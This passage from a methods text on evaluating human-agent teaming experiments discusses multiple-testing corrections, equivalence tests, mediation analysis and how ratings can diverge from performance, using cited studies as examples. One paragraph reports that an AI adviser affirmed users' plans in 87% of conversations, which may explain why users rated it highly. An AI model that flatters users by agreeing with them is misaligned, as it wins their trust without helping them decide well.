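Researchers also have to decide whether a simulation is realistic enough. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), participants guarded computer servers in two university buildings with the help of patrolling robots. Fourteen walked around the real buildings, and 14 others moved through an on-screen copy. Each person completed three 15-minute trials, with a trust rating beforehand and questionnaires after each trial.

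Performance, trust and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the real buildings and the simulation. In the last trial, workload was higher in the real buildings (69.6 out of 100, compared with 58.3, p = .046), although the difference over all three trials was not significant. People in the real buildings reported more physical demand, while those in the simulation reported more mental demand.

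Interviews and comments during the task suggest that people also worked differently. In the real buildings, most stayed in the monitoring room and watched the screens. In the simulation, they were more likely to patrol and try to predict the next attack. Higher situation awareness was associated with better performance only in the simulation.

Dallas and colleagues are more confident than their data justify when they conclude that simulation is a good substitute for measuring performance and general human factors. With 14 people in each group, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations, so it could miss considerable differences in trust or performance. The differences in strategy are also a reason for caution, because a new display might help people who patrol without helping people who stay in one room.

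The vehicle task has less of this problem, since its operators would sit at a screen in the field too. But the laboratory leaves out the rest of the job, including other duties, long shifts and serious consequences.

### A timetable for two and a half hours

This example compares low and high transparency in the vehicle task, and each operator uses both. It allows an average of 30 seconds per mission, including feedback.

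| Start | Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Consent and questions about background and general trust in automation | 5 |
| 0:05 | Instructions and a short quiz | 20 |
| 0:25 | Unaided practice, up to 30 missions, until the operator reaches a set standard | 15 |
| 0:40 | Introduction to the agent and 10 practice missions with each display | 15 |
| 0:55 | First display, 50 missions | 25 |
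| 1:20 | Workload, trust and usability questionnaires | 5 |
| 1:25 | Break | 5 |
| 1:30 | Unaided block, 20 missions | 10 |
| 1:40 | Workload and self-confidence ratings | 2 |
| 1:42 | Second display, 50 missions | 25 |
| 2:07 | Workload, trust and usability questionnaires | 5 |
| 2:12 | Short interview, including which display the operator prefers | 8 |
| 2:20 | Spare time for breaks and technical problems | 10 |

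Half the operators start with one display and half with the other, with the unaided block in the middle of the session. Averaged over both orders, each display also falls in the middle, so all three conditions come after a similar amount of practice. The practice missions with the agent include a few wrong recommendations, so that every operator has seen one before the measured missions begin.

After every tenth mission with the agent, operators answer one trust question that is worded the same as an item on the later questionnaire. Any freeze probes go in extra missions run in the spare time.

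Five minutes is generous for the questionnaires. In *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance*, a flight simulation study, people completed the full weighted workload index on a tablet in about 30 seconds. The index requires 21 answers, so they spent well under two seconds on each. Operators seeing the questions for the first time will need longer to read them properly.

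## Analysing several outcomes from one experiment

Each operator's session produces scores for accuracy, decision time, workload, trust and usability. Suppose the new display affects none of them. A test of one outcome at the usual threshold of p < .05 still has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. If all five outcomes are tested and they are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − .95⁵, or about 23%. With 20 outcomes, it is 64%.

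Outcomes from the same operators are rarely independent, because someone who likes a display tends to rate it well on everything. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one false positive but makes false positives more likely to occur together. Three favourable ratings from the same people may therefore be only slightly more convincing than one.

Drug regulators have written detailed guidance on this problem because a company whose drug fails on one outcome has an incentive to promote it on another. EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) explains that false claims become more likely when someone can choose the most favourable of several results. A claim that requires success on every outcome leaves no such choice, so it needs no correction for multiple testing. For example, a team that will buy a display only if it improves accuracy and lowers workload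 can test each at the .05 level.

That team is more likely to miss a real improvement, though. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) explains why. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each of two independent effects, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. Raising each chance to 90% gives an 81% chance of detecting both, but requires more participants.

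### Three ways to limit false positives

Usually any one of several outcomes could support a claim, so experimenters need a rule for which results count. The strictest rule is to test the secondary outcomes only if the test of the primary outcome is significant. If the display has no effect on the primary outcome, that first test is significant only 5% of the time, so the experimenters make a false claim of any kind at most 5% of the time. If the display does affect the primary outcome, only the secondary outcomes can produce false positives.

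The secondary outcomes still need their own method. One option is a fixed order, in which the experimenters rank these outcomes in advance and test each at .05 until one fails. This can rule out an outcome with strong evidence behind it. In an example from the FDA, the first outcome has p = .59 and the second p = .001, so the second cannot count as significant. It would have been significant if the .05 had been split equally, with each outcome tested at .025.

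Holm's correction does not require ranking the outcomes in advance. The experimenters sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With m outcomes, they compare the smallest with .05/m, the next with .05/(m − 1), and so on up to .05, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. This keeps the chance of one or more false positives at or below 5%, however the outcomes are correlated. For example, suppose a display has no effect on three of five outcomes. When the experimenters reach the first of those three, they have tested at most two other outcomes, so the threshold is no higher than .05/3. The chance that any of the three p-values falls below .05/3 is at most 3 × .05/3 = .05.

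In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the average share of claimed effects that are false. Their thresholds rise faster than Holm's, with .05 × 1/m for the smallest p-value, .05 × 2/m for the next, and so on. The experimenters find the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then accept that result and all those with smaller p-values. They are more likely to make a false claim than with Holm's correction, but they will usually make more true claims too.

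Controlling the false discovery rate suits someone searching through 30 questionnaire items for ideas to test again. It is less suitable for a final claim, because adding outcomes that the display obviously affects makes it easier for a doubtful outcome to reach significance. The procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. None of the methods that the FDA lists controls the false discovery rate.

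For most experiments with one agent and two displays, a sensible plan is to test the primary outcome at .05 and, if the result is significant, apply Holm's correction to the secondary outcomes at the full .05. The FDA allows this combination. EMEA adds that a change in a secondary outcome does not support a separate claim if it follows directly from the change in the primary one. For example, depression may lift when a patient recovers from schizophrenia, but this does not show that the drug is an antidepressant. Similarly, if a display improves accuracy, a better rating on the performance item of the workload index is not a second benefit.

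### The 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues

In their 2025 vehicle experiment, Gegoff and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of explanatory information from the effect of the recommendation. They gave 46 students no explanatory information, 48 a medium amount and 48 a high amount. Everyone completed one block of 60 missions with recommendations and one without. The medium and high groups also judged after each mission whether the system's information was accurate. The researchers expected the information to help most when there was no recommendation, because operators would then have more reason to study it.

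| Average over both blocks | No extra information | Medium | High | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for correct decisions | 14.2 s | 19.9 s | 15.7 s | < .001 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | Not compared | 2.14 | 2.57 | .004 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 | .01 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | Not compared | 57.4 | 62.6 | .04 |

The effect of information on accuracy was not significant (p = .11). Gegoff and colleagues did not name a primary outcome, but accuracy is a natural choice for one in this illustration. The next table shows the threshold each result would have to meet.

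| Outcome | p | Holm, four secondary outcomes | Holm, all five outcomes | False discovery rate, all five outcomes | Secondary outcomes only if accuracy succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time | < .001 | .0125, passes | .0100, passes | .01, passes | Not tested |
| Trust | .004 | .0167, passes | .0125, passes | .02, passes | Not tested |
| Workload | .01 | .0250, passes | .0167, passes | .03, passes | Not tested |
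| Usability | .04 | .0500, passes | .0250, fails | .04, passes | Not tested |
| Accuracy | .11 | Not included | Not tested | .05, fails | .05, fails |

Usability passes at .04 in the false discovery rate column because its p-value is about .035 before rounding.

With Holm's correction, all four secondary outcomes are significant if they form their own group, but usability is no longer significant if the group includes accuracy. Under the strict rule, none of the four is confirmatory. All three analyses are legitimate, so experimenters have to write down the method and the list of outcomes before they see any results. Testing accuracy at .05 and then the secondary outcomes at a separate .05 allows a total false positive rate of nearly 10%. The FDA expects a single limit to cover primary and secondary outcomes together.

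A result that is not confirmatory can still be true. The effect on decision time would remain significant even if the experimenters divided .05 by the number of tests in the paper. Unlike a regulator, who must decide whether to let a company make a claim, a researcher can report the effect as strong exploratory evidence and repeat the experiment with decision time as the primary outcome.

The p-values also come from different comparisons. The tests for time and workload compared all three groups, but those for trust and usability compared only medium with high information, because operators with neither extra information nor a recommendation had no system to rate. Decisions were faster and workload was lower with high information than with medium, but the group with no extra information was the fastest of all and reported the lowest workload. Gegoff and colleagues' summary of the results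 as faster decisions and lower workload with increased information is therefore true only of the step from medium to high. A designer deciding whether to add any information would draw the opposite conclusion about speed from one choosing between medium and high.

#### Forty tests

The main results include 40 significance tests. If nothing in the experiment had any effect, about two would be significant at the .05 level by chance, but 21 were. Some of the effects are therefore clearly real, although individual results near .05 remain doubtful.

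Operators were slightly better at judging the accuracy of the system's information without recommendations than with them (94% compared with 93%, p = .04). This result matters a great deal to the argument of Gegoff and colleagues, who take it as a sign that people study information more closely when they aren't told what to choose. But they report the effect of recommendations on six outcomes, and this result would not stay significant after either Holm's correction or the false discovery rate procedure across those six. Higher accuracy with recommendations (89% compared with 85%, p < .001) and faster correct decisions (16.1 seconds compared with 17.4, p = .004) would stay significant under both.

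The researchers had also planned 18 comparisons between particular groups. In one of them, operators who received recommendations and medium or high levels of extra information chose the right vehicle on 91% of missions, half a standard deviation better than those who received recommendations alone (p = .01). Without recommendations, there was no significant difference.

Ten of the 18 planned comparisons have p-values below .05. All ten pass the false discovery rate procedure, but only three, all concerning decision time, pass Holm's correction. The accuracy result passes Holm's correction when it is applied to the four accuracy comparisons, but not when it is applied to all 18. If the researchers had named this comparison as their primary outcome, it would have needed no correction. Earlier vehicle experiments had found the same benefit, which gave the researchers a reason to be interested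 in the comparison and makes the result more believable than an isolated p-value of .01.

Gegoff and colleagues go further and conclude that information improved accuracy only when it came with recommendations. To support "only", they would need to show that the benefit was larger with recommendations than without, because one effect can be significant and another not even when the two barely differ. The interaction, which tests that difference, was not significant (p = .28). This test covered all three information groups, and a comparison of some information with none might have been more sensitive, but they do not report one.

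#### Signs of harm

Regulators are less strict about evidence of harm than about evidence of benefit. According to EMEA, a harmful effect on an important outcome such as mortality can block a licence even if the outcome was not part of the confirmatory plan, while an unexpected benefit after a failed primary outcome calls for another study. Correcting for multiple tests would also be counterproductive when the tests are only meant to flag possible risks, because it would hide some of them. Experimenters can treat correct rejections in the same way. If operators accept many more wrong recommendations with the new display, the experimenters should report this prominently, even if the difference would not be significant after Holm's correction.

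### "No significant difference"

Researchers also make a mistake when they treat a non-significant result as proof that nothing changed. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and nearly all of them based the conclusion on a non-significant test. Such a test may have had too few participants to detect an effect.

A medical study shows how much uncertainty can remain after a non-significant result. In *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues (2026) tested TraumaFlow, a tablet program for doctors treating severely injured patients. It displays questions during treatment, recommends actions based on medical guidelines, and fills in most of the record. Eighteen junior doctors at a German trauma centre used it in 30 cases. For the workload comparison,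 seven doctors rated ten other cases in which they used only the usual paper form.

Workload on the unweighted Task Load Index averaged 35.0 with TraumaFlow (standard deviation 12.4) and 34.7 without it (standard deviation 15.3). These almost identical averages do not establish that the program leaves workload unchanged, because the difference between them is imprecisely estimated. Its standard error is √(12.4²/30 + 15.3²/10), or about 5.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −11 to +12. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a reduction in workload of almost a third to an increase of a third.

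Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that the 40 cases are independent. Eight of the doctors accounted for 20 of the TraumaFlow cases, and three doctors in the comparison group also gave repeated ratings. The researchers also did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the patients and doctors may have differed between groups.

A comparison of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in workload only if the true difference were at least around 15 points. Bruckelt and colleagues calculated that ten cases would be enough, but they assumed an effect of a full standard deviation. They word their conclusion carefully, reporting "no measurable reduction in workload". They also mention lower physical demand with TraumaFlow than with paper (4.5 compared with 14.5, p = .077). The standard deviation in the paper group was 27.2, nearly twice that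 group's average, so one or two unusually strenuous cases could have produced most of the gap.

The study had better evidence about how complete the records were. Doctors completed 20.5 of 25 sections with TraumaFlow and 18.4 on the paper form for the same patients (p = .002). They filled in the paper form second, when they may have been tired of documenting the case. However, paper-only records from 30 earlier patients averaged 18.6 completed sections, so fatigue is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

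The 2025 vehicle experiment has a similar problem. Workload averaged 56.1 with extra information and 51.3 without it. Gegoff and colleagues describe this as no difference (p = .05), but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 10 points. Extra information probably increased workload, though the amount is uncertain.

### Equivalence tests

Nobody can show that a difference is exactly zero, but experimenters can show that it is too small to matter. They first choose a margin, such as 5 points of workload in either direction. Then they run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference at or below −5 and another to rule out a difference at or above +5:

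t₁ = (difference + margin) / standard error

t₂ = (difference − margin) / standard error

If t₁ is high enough and t₂ is low enough to be significant at .05, the two displays count as equivalent. A quicker way to get the same answer is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and check that all of it lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.

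In the TraumaFlow study, the 90% interval for workload runs from about −9.2 to +9.8. With a margin of 10 points, t₁ is 1.93 and t₂ is −1.82. Both are just beyond the critical values of ±1.77, so the two conditions would count as equivalent. With a margin of 5 points they would not, because t₂ is only −0.88. Choosing the 10-point margin after seeing the interval would be the same as choosing a primary outcome after seeing the p-values. If the interval were slightly wider because the same doctors rated several cases, the conditions would not count as equivalent with a margin of 10 either.

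An equivalence test and an ordinary test together can produce four results:

| | Interval inside the margin | Interval crosses the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly different from zero | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter | There is a difference, and it may be large enough to matter |
| Not significantly different from zero | Any difference is too small to matter | The experiment has not settled the question |

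With a margin of 5 points, the TraumaFlow result belongs in the bottom right cell, along with many of the non-significant ratings in this field.

Sometimes only one direction of change matters. A hospital that wants TraumaFlow for its better records may only need to know that the program does not add much work. It can then skip the lower bound and use a non-inferiority test, which tests whether the increase is smaller than the margin.

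Showing that two conditions are equivalent takes a lot of data. Lakens calculates that an 80% chance of success with separate groups requires 70 people per group for a margin of 0.5 standard deviations, 191 for a margin of 0.3, and 1,713 for a margin of 0.1. These figures assume that the true difference is zero.

Testing everyone with both displays helps here too. The number of operators needed is then about 8.6 × (s/margin)², where s is the standard deviation of the operators' changes in score between displays. *The use of virtual reality to reduce stress among night-shift anesthesiologists*, a clinical trial plan, reports an s of 12.1 for the Task Load Index in 14 people. If scores in the vehicle task varied by the same amount, experimenters would need about 13 operators for a margin of 10 points, 50 for a margin of 5 and 140 for a margin of 3. An estimate from 14 people is rough, so it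 would be wise to recruit more operators than these figures suggest.

### The smallest difference that matters

The margin should depend on how the result will be used. For accuracy, the experimenters can often work it out from the consequences of errors. A margin of two percentage points means one extra wrong vehicle in every 50 missions, and a defence force can say whether it would accept that in return for faster decisions.

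Ratings have no natural unit, so researchers often compare changes in ratings with changes that people report directly. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, which patients mark on a 100-millimetre line. The smallest important difference is 9 millimetres, the change at which patients start to call themselves "slightly better" rather than "equal". Experimenters could do the same for workload by asking operators who have used two displays how much easier or harder the second felt, if at all. The average change in workload rating among those who answer "slightly easier" is a reasonable estimate of the smallest difference that people notice. It would be best to collect these answers in a pilot study, so that the main results cannot influence the margin.

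Experts can also set a margin by judgement. In *Investigating non-inferiority of internet-delivered versus face-to-face cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia (CBT-I)*, most of the clinicians involved agreed that a difference of less than 2 points on a 28-point insomnia scale would not make a treatment inferior. The researchers compared this with half a standard deviation, a common rule of thumb, which came to 2.3 points. They treated 2 points as an upper limit for the margin, because a difference patients can safely ignore must be smaller than one just large enough to matter.

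When researchers have no basis for any of these methods, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to study. With 100 people per group, that gives a margin of about 0.41 standard deviations. This margin is fixed in advance, but it depends on the budget rather than on what matters to operators. A small experiment has a wide margin, so researchers can declare two displays equivalent when they differ by an amount operators would notice. Researchers who use this method should state the margin in points so that readers can judge whether it is small.

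### Trust and performance in the same experiment

The correlation between operators' trust in the agent and their performance is weak evidence of what would happen if a designer raised trust.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 students steered a simulated ship past another ship with advice from an aid called Caskade. The aid was right on 28 of the 32 occasions when a turn was necessary. At the end, students rated how much they had trusted it on a ten-point scale. Trust correlated .45 with how often they followed the advice and .36 with their total score. How often they followed the advice correlated .62 with total score.

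Pharmer and colleagues report the correlation of .36 as not significant. With 72 people it would have been significant (p = .002), and the significance levels they give would fit a sample of only about 20 to 30. Perhaps many students skipped the questionnaire. But even a precisely estimated correlation of .36 would have several possible explanations.

Trust may have led students to follow the advice, which was usually better than their own judgement. Good scores could just as plausibly have led to trust, because students saw their score after every trial and rated their trust only at the end. Some students may also have understood the task better, which could have improved their steering and helped them see that the aid was usually right.

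Even if trust did improve scores, the effect would depend on how often the aid was right. Students followed 72% of its correct turn recommendations and 68% of its wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. More trust would probably have raised their scores, because most of the extra advice they accepted would have been right. If the aid had usually been wrong, the same increase in trust would have lowered their scores.

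Pooling operators who used agents of different reliability can also create a correlation between trust and decision time, just as it can between trust and reliance. In the 2023 vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, operators with the more reliable agent trusted it more and made correct decisions faster (14.3 seconds compared with 17.2). Even if trust and decision time were unrelated within each group, pooling the groups would produce a correlation of about −.12 between them, nearly as strong as Patton's average for trust and reliance.

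#### Mediation

Researchers often try to go beyond correlation with a mediation analysis, which splits a display's effect into a part that works through trust and a part that does not. Because experimenters assign displays at random, they can be confident that the display caused any change in trust or accuracy. But they do not assign trust at random, and as *On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out, something else may still affect both trust and the outcome.

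An invented example shows how wrong the analysis can be. Suppose accuracy depends only on whether operators understand how the agent makes mistakes. Those who understand choose correctly on 90% of missions and give a trust rating of 4. The others choose correctly on 80% and give a rating of 3. Suppose also that 30% of operators understand with the old display and 60% with the new one.

| | Old display | New display | Difference |
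|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who understand the agent | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Average trust | 3.3 | 3.6 | +0.3 |
| Average accuracy | 83% | 86% | +3 points |

Trust has no effect on accuracy in this example, but a mediation analysis would attribute the whole improvement to it (0.3 × 10 = 3 points). This is because each extra point of trust goes with 10 extra points of accuracy, and operators with the same trust are equally accurate with either display. If a designer gave the agent a friendlier voice that raised everyone's trust by 0.3 but taught them nothing, accuracy would stay the same.

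The analysis is valid only if the researchers have measured and adjusted for everything that affects both trust and accuracy, which they cannot check from the data. *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data* (2021) makes the same point about a study in which people's confidence in their ability to look for work was supposed to explain the results of a job-search programme, but had not been randomly assigned. In the vehicle task, background questionnaires may not be enough because operators develop their understanding of the agent during the session.

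Running another experiment does not completely remove the assumption. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) notes that even randomisation cannot guarantee that it holds. This is because the analysis relies on how an operator would perform with one display while having the trust they would have had with the other, a combination nobody can observe. The paper recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers work out how much the result would change if the assumption were wrong. If a weak hidden influence could remove the effect attributed to trust, readers should not rely heavily on that finding.

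Experimenters can test how trust affects operators' decisions by trying to change trust directly. They could keep the agent and display the same but tell half the operators that experts think highly of the agent. If hit rates rise and correct rejections fall in that group, the description has made operators more willing to agree with the agent without making them better judges of its advice. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the description could also affect effort, so experimenters should record how long operators spend checking the advice.

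When a separate experiment is impossible, researchers can at least ask operators about trust halfway through and compare their ratings with their accuracy in the second half. This ensures that second-half accuracy did not influence the ratings. However, success in the first half could have influenced them, and an operator who is good at the task will probably do well in both halves, so trust could correlate with later accuracy without affecting it.

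## Weighing ratings against task results

A new display can change operators' decisions, their ratings or both, and one can get better while the other gets worse. Experimenters first have to decide whether a higher or lower score is better for each rating. Lower workload and higher usability are usually improvements if decisions don't get worse. Higher trust isn't an improvement by itself, because operators may already trust the agent too much.

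### Better decisions and better ratings

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked operators to send a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles on missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Operators completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third added its uncertainty, for example about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The agent was wrong on three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent.

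Bhaskara reports acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays and how they differ from the rates for the plain one. Readers can calculate overall accuracy from these rates because the agent was right on five of every eight missions.

| | Plans only | Plans and reasons | Plans, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | about 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong advice rejected | about 55% | 67% | 81% |
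| Overall accuracy | about 68% | about 80% | about 86% |

An operator who accepted every suggestion from the agent would have scored 62.5%, so people did much better than the agent alone, especially with the fullest display. They rated both fuller displays more usable than the plain one, and trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the plain one. Workload and decision time did not differ significantly.

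Trust rose even though operators rejected more of the agent's wrong advice, so a higher trust rating doesn't necessarily mean that operators are more willing to agree with the agent. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this research, suggests that people can trust an unreliable agent more when it reveals its uncertainty, because they trust it to indicate when it may be wrong.

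*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Barnes and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar experiment in which operators defended a base. Operators again performed better with the fuller displays, and their workload did not rise significantly, but they took longer to decide, probably because they had more to read.

Accounts differ on what the three displays contained. Stowers and colleagues describe a plain display, one with reasons, and one with reasons and uncertainty. According to the 2018 review, all three displays gave reasons, the second added predicted outcomes, and the third then added uncertainty. If the review is right, the experiment can't show what reasons add, because operators had them with every display.

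Both experiments found higher trust, but on different parts of the questionnaire. Mercado and colleagues found higher trust in the agent's suggestions, but not in its analysis of information. The review reports that trust in the agent's analysis rose in the second experiment. Bhaskara also describes an early report of the second experiment, in which the display that showed uncertainty had the highest hit rate but the lowest usability score. That report gave no significance tests.

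When decisions and ratings both improve, experimenters can conclude that the display was better for this task and this agent, and that operators did not find it a burden. They should then check whether decisions improved both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Decisions improved in both cases in Mercado's experiment, but not in the Western Australian vehicle task.

### What the pooled vehicle experiments hide

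Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. High transparency raised the hit rate and sensitivity and made correct decisions faster. However, operators did not reject significantly more wrong advice, and they were more inclined to agree with the advice. High transparency also lowered workload and raised trust and usability, though these results come from five of the experiments because the sixth mixed the two displays in a single block.

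The higher hit rate alone can produce the stronger bias, so the bias need not be a separate warning. Suppose operators accept 35% of wrong advice with either display, and accept 88% of correct advice with low transparency and 92% with high. Sensitivity then rises from 1.56 to 1.79, and the bias measure c falls from −0.40 to −0.51, although operators accept wrong advice no more often.

Ratings could easily hide a display's failure to help operators when an agent's advice is wrong. If the agent is right on 80% of missions, operators who rate a whole block are mostly rating missions with correct advice. Suppose the display lowers workload from 50 to 44 on the 40 missions with correct advice and leaves it at 50 on the 10 with wrong advice. The average falls to 45.2, which doesn't show that workload stayed the same on those 10 missions. If operators stop checking the advice, workload falls on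 those missions too, and the average drops further. Agreeing without checking is also quick and simple, which can raise usability scores.

Experimenters who collect a workload rating after every mission can separate the ratings for missions with correct advice from those for missions with wrong advice. If workload ratings drop sharply on missions with wrong advice while correct rejections stay flat or fall, operators are probably checking the advice less.

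Differences in the agents' errors may explain why transparency helped people reject wrong advice in Mercado's experiment but not in the vehicle task. Mercado's agent displayed accurate information, and operators could compare its reasons with what they knew from other messages. The Recommender's display contains the mistake itself, such as a delay of 10 minutes instead of 14, which operators have to find in an otherwise convincing bar graph. Mercado's agent was also wrong more often, which gave operators more reason to check. The 2023 vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues fits this second explanation. As Tatasciore and colleagues note, higher transparency helped operators reject wrong advice from the less reliable agent but did not prevent misuse of the more reliable one.

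Transparency can also make people worse at catching errors. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and others in which more transparency lowered both correct rejections and sensitivity.

### Better ratings without better decisions

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The lottery was real, so the choice could cost them money. Some first discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided without advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

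People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91). But their donations did not differ significantly. They gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 without advice.

This is good evidence that people can greatly prefer one adviser without acting differently. It is weaker evidence that trust has no effect on behaviour, because the two kinds of adviser gave almost the same advice. When they suggested an amount, the AI's average was £36.70 and the human advisers' was £35.90. A better test would have the more trusted adviser give different advice from the less trusted one.

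The paper's full title adds that neither kind of advice changes incentivised behaviour, but the data don't support a claim that strong. The 95% confidence interval for AI advice compared with no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so AI advice could have reduced donations by as much as a third. The experiment also can't show whether anyone decided better or worse, because no donation amount is correct.

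The favourable ratings may partly reflect how often the AI agreed with people. It affirmed what they were planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and people who found their adviser more agreeable also found it less manipulative. When ratings improve but decisions don't change, experimenters should look for explanations like this one, and for simpler ones such as a more attractive screen.

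The next check is an equivalence test on performance. If it shows that operators perform equally well with both displays, within the test's margin, the experimenters can justifiably choose the one with better ratings. If the test is inconclusive, they know only that operators like that display.

### Better decisions without better ratings

The third display in Mercado's experiment added uncertainty information to the second. This raised the rejection of wrong advice from 67% to 81%, but usability, trust and workload did not differ significantly between the two displays. A designer who compared them on ratings alone might have removed the uncertainty information as clutter.

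People may not give a display credit for helping them avoid an error, especially if they never learn that they avoided it. Ratings that don't improve are therefore no reason to doubt that performance did. If performance was the primary outcome, the ratings don't have to confirm the improvement.

The experimenters still need to check whether the ratings could have detected a downside. In the TraumaFlow trial, for instance, records became more complete and average workload barely changed, but the workload estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large increase. They should also check whether the improvement persists when operators are free to ignore the new information. In the 2025 vehicle experiments, operators who could choose whether to open the fuller display did so on only about two in five missions, even though it took just one click.

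### Ratings and results in opposite directions

A worse rating can mean that operators are doing what the designers wanted. In the first convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, the group that accepted the fewest of the agent's wrong suggestions also gave it the lowest trust and usability ratings.

The same can happen with workload. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, some operators saw whether the agent was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of both the wrong and the correct advice, took longer, and reported more workload, presumably because they were checking the advice. The confidence information did not improve overall accuracy. Still, if the extra workload did come from checking, an experimenter who treated it as a fault would have been trying to remove the checking.

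People can also think well of a tool that is harming their results. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, report a clear case in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task.

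The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine learning experts were even further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers' mistake is better established, because even a 2% slowdown is 22 percentage points away from what they believed. Both figures depend on self-reports, since the programmers also recorded how long each task took. But recording the time for one task is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. Each programmer did each task only once, so they could not compare how long the same task took under different conditions.

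The average answer had the wrong sign even though this question was directly about performance, unlike trust and usability questionnaires. An operator in the vehicle task has an advantage in judging performance, because feedback after every mission shows whether the decision was right. Someone supervising an agent on long tasks may get no such feedback.

#### METR's later studies

The slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025 and is out of date as a guide to current ones. METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% among the ten programmers who had taken part before, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among the 47 new programmers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

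METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because programmers' opinions of AI affected which people and tasks entered the experiment. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Programmers who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited, so it was hard to measure how long each task took.

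Task results can also be misleading. When ratings and results conflict, experimenters should check who dropped out, which tasks are missing, and whether the score still measures what they intended. If it does, they should base their main claim on the task result. Interviews or recordings can help explain what people were rating.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems. Everyone got the same task, making a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, and was randomly assigned either a newer model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6. This meant that participants couldn't hold back tasks and none had to work without AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot only compares two models, it can't show how much either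 one helps compared with no AI.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The workers estimated that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast (the median answer) but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR expected this difference because people also use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

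METR suspects that even the lower figures may be too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions about value. METR could inspect public work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. But no one timed these people with and without AI, so the survey can't show how wrong they were. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had collected both beliefs and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

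### The case for keeping ratings

Designers who compare displays only by performance on a short task can miss strain that ratings reveal. In an experiment by Bond, people directed drones by voice using displays with low, medium or high transparency. Task performance and situation awareness did not change with the display, but workload increased with transparency, and participants became overwhelmed.

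The result is a good reason to worry about using the fullest display on a long shift, but it does not establish that performance would fail, because performance did not fail in this experiment. To support that claim, experimenters would have to lengthen the session or add a second task, and find that performance deteriorates first for the people or displays with the highest workload ratings.

Ratings may also predict whether people will use a system when they have a choice. METR's difficulties with recruitment show how strong such preferences can be. In its survey, the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and relied on estimated salaries.

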